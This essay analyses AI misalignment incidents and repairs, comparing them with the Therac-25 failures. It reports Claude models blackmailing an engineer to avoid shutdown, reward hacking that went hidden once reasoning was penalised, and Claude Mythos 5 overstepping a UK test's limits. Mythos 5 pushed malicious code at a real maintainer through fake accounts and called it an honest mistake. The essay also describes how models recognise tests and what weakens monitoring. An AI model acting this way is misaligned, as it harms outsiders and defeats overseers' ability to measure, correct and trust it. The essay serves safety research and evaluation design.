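Anthropic has tried to repair a failure that it did not cause deliberately. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

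They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This diagnosis is useful but much coarser than AECL's at Tyler, because it identifies a kind of training the model lacked but not the calculation that led to a threat.

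The researchers first tried the obvious repair, which was to fine-tune Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They used about 10,000 examples, some 30 million tokens, in which the AI had a similar incentive to misbehave but did not. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

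Training on cases that resemble the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

A less direct repair, training on conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations improved results on the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly lower than with no repair.

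AECL's repair removed the editing error from the program, though it did not fix the counter. Training a model on cases like those in a test, by contrast, can leave the underlying problem in the model while making the test unable to detect it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such cases, is an example of this. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from the activations associated with that recognition, it misbehaved roughly 8 per cent of the time.

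It isn't clear that training on test-like cases taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests, because a more capable model might have learned to do so anyway. Either way, the result of zero measured the wrong thing. Looking inside the model revealed this problem, which more test questions would have missed.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A Google training run is a clearer example of a correction that hid the problem. Models that learn by reinforcement often find shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests for a task without doing the task. Developers can penalise the shortcuts they detect. In this run, the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, where it might openly discuss the shortcut it was about to take.

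Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) highlighted on the forum LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone watching only those words would have thought the correction was working. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

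As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent over the same number of tasks, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Someone who relies on reading the reasoning would then miss about four times as many shortcuts as before.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, since a model may learn more of them during training anyway. The run was also small and not part of any released model. Still, it is a measured example of training that turns an evident failure into a hidden one, as the former ExxonMobil engineer feared. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing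 Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite it as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Partial tools in daily use

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a neural network works, by breaking the network into understandable parts and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in a 2025 essay.

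One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative even without a misplaced penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

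The team has had more success translating a model's activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

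This training does not require the description to be true as a reader would understand it. Two copies of a model could in principle settle on wording that works for reconstruction but misleads people. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. When they used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without writing that it had. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had caused the misalignment.

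That last result is encouraging for diagnosis, because someone investigating a real failure may not know which part of an enormous training set to suspect. But somebody had planted the fault, so the agents knew there was one to find.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors on its models in everyday use that are built on tools for translating activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. AECL took a similar view of its consultant's code inspection when it fitted interlocks as well.

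## The UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project

In most experiments on misbehaving models, researchers choose the misbehaviour in advance. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate a case it had not planned. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Nobody has traced this behaviour to a faulty line of code, and there may not be one. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI's relied largely on re-running the situation under different conditions.

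### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

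In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then turned to the unrelated project, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer publicly warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code.

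On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It had also given the models internet access to download tools, so Mythos 5 did not break out of anything to reach the maintainer. AISI says these conditions do not reflect how the public gets such models. That is true, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited security organisations without the classifiers built into Fable 5, the related model available to the public.

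AISI also made mistakes in some of the tasks. The instructions prohibited using the network that the model needed for the intended solution, so the challenge was impossible to solve within the rules. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. But AISI says unsanctioned behaviour also occurred in runs where the model had everything it needed.

### Replaying the attack

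A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how they used this to change the information Mythos 5 had. They edited a summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and let it continue. Another program, with no internet connection, made up realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach a real person.

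The original summary called the project's maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the maintainer was not an authorised target and a warning of consequences for real people. They ran 225 replays for each of ten models, 25 with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on in steps of two up to 16. They counted a replay as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

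The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, which implies a true rate of at least 89 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

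Finally, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three concerning, but the drop from 25 to three is at least as informative. It shows that the replays could reveal a change in behaviour, which makes it a more convincing result that clarifying the facts that made an attack wrong stopped none of the attacks.

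The replays have two weaknesses. The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the model received the clarifications along with a plan that did not take most of them into account. The researchers also averaged over random selections of clarifications, so the results cannot show whether any particular one mattered.

Other models showed the same inconsistency. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. These models were resuming an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, so their results do not show that they would have started one. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

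### A repeatable failure without a located cause

At Tyler, Fritz Hager could produce Malfunction 54 at will with one typing sequence. Resuming Mythos 5 from the saved summary produced an attack just as dependably, but the attack was already well under way at the point the summary came from. In the original test, Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in only nine of 43 runs, and no known input makes it start an attack every time.

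AECL also learned from Hager's sequence where to look in the code, but the replays did not show which part of Mythos 5 to examine. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They call their evidence for this indirect because, much like Hager, who did not have the source code, they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

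The indirect evidence comes mostly from the model's mistakes. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which supposedly marked it as a planted target. Many human programmers use such tools. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, the correct year. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

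Mythos 5's answers also got worse as the attack went on. In the 25 replays with all the clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn, and the longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during those replays. It judged that the new information was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, evidence for a link in one, and neither in the other six.

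Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for believing what suits you. Here it need only mean that the model states conclusions that suit its task. It is unclear whether those statements caused the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which it attacked contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of the calculation behind its actions, and interpretability tools might show what else contributed.

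### A hundred other scenarios

The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July incident was a fluke, each with a permitted target and some unrelated outsiders. They ran eight models through every challenge two to five times and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
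|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

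GPT-5.5's figure was zero, but the model mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its zero may be too low.

Anthropic's three later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked. On these figures alone, Anthropic would appear to have nearly solved the problem within a few months.

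### When the model recognises the test

The models' written reasoning makes that improvement much harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs that it was in an alignment evaluation. The later Anthropic models raised it much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to their better behaviour, while AISI says it cannot rule out that they behaved better because they recognised the test.

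This is the biggest difference between the Therac-25 and current AI models. The Therac-25 gave false readings, but it did not behave differently when it was being tested. The same keystrokes at the same speed would have triggered the editing error whether a patient or a measuring instrument lay under the beam, so once Hager had the right sequence, his test showed what the machine would do to a patient.

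A model that recognises tests breaks this link. Suppose that it attacks in 60 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *q* of the runs, the measured attack rate is

(1 − *q*) × 60%

At *q* = 2 per cent, the measured rate is 58.8 per cent. At *q* = 96 per cent, it is 2.4 per cent, although the model's behaviour in situations it takes to be real has not changed.

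The second value of *q* is realistic. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes another UK test, in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been sure of this, so some of those runs may still show how it would normally act. But if only the other 4 per cent counted, a test of 300 runs would leave 12, and a model that attacked in none of those 12 could still have an attack rate as high as 22 per cent.

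Real work seems to arouse much less suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI, which found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. That figure concerns a different company's model and a slightly different suspicion, but it suggests that any good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would mostly disappear in ordinary use.

There is some evidence that the improvement is real, but it is weak. When the later Anthropic models held back, they mostly gave the right reason, that the attack was out of scope or harmful, but a model that suspected a test might write the same thing.

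It would be better to measure directly how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because Anthropic had already measured this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

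Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that decides nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would if it thought the target was real. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replays, and its figure of 32 per cent in the table is hard to interpret. They still advise evaluators to take misbehaviour by suspicious models seriously, because in July Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated when it was real.

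### An ordinary design failure

One can describe the July incident with hardly any reference to the model's motives or reasoning. Willison summed it up by saying that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. On this reading, AISI connected a system built to attack computers to the open internet, removed its filters, gave it some impossible tasks and did not monitor it. The lesson would then be the same one the Therac-25 teaches, that a dangerous machine needs protection that does not depend on its software behaving well.

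AISI's account supports much of this. The institute says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AECL made a similar mistake when it reused old software without the old interlocks. AISI also had no monitoring that could block an action during a test. It had never told the models not to use their internet access against outsiders, because it had not been clear that well-trained models needed that instruction. The replays suggest that the instruction would have helped a great deal.

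In September Anthropic described four similar incidents in tests built by one of its partners, where a configuration error let Claude models reach the open internet. Those models were worse informed than Mythos 5 was in July, because their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access.

The design reading explains why real people became targets. In a closed network, Mythos 5 could have made the same decisions without affecting anyone. The design reading also explains why the behaviour lasted three days, and it suggests blocking outside connections, a repair that doesn't require understanding the model. Such a block meets the conditions for an independent safeguard. AISI has since stopped giving models open internet access by default in these tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adopts the same principle that Ed Miller of the FDA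 adopted in 1987, that a system's surroundings must prevent harm whether or not the system behaves as expected.

The test's design does not explain why the models differed, because all seven had internet access and no filters. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never did so in their 44 combined runs. If those five had shared Mythos 5's rate, the chance of seeing no such run would have been about 1 in 30,000. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, when later runs found and used accounts and messages that one run had left online. But the models also differed widely under similar conditions in the 100 simulated scenarios, where no earlier run could have helped a later one.

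A fault in the model's training would explain these differences, as well as the attacks in runs with correct instructions and the mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. It would not explain why a government institute's test could reach a stranger's software project.

For AISI's purposes the design repair matters more, because it can protect outsiders from any model AISI tests, including one nobody has studied. Companies that use AI agents can't copy it as freely. A company can keep an agent off the internet if the agent's work is internal, but an agent that contributes to public software has to be able to submit code to strangers. In that case the company can require a person to approve each submission, which would be slow, or rely on the model to respect limits that Mythos 5 ignored even though it could describe them correctly.
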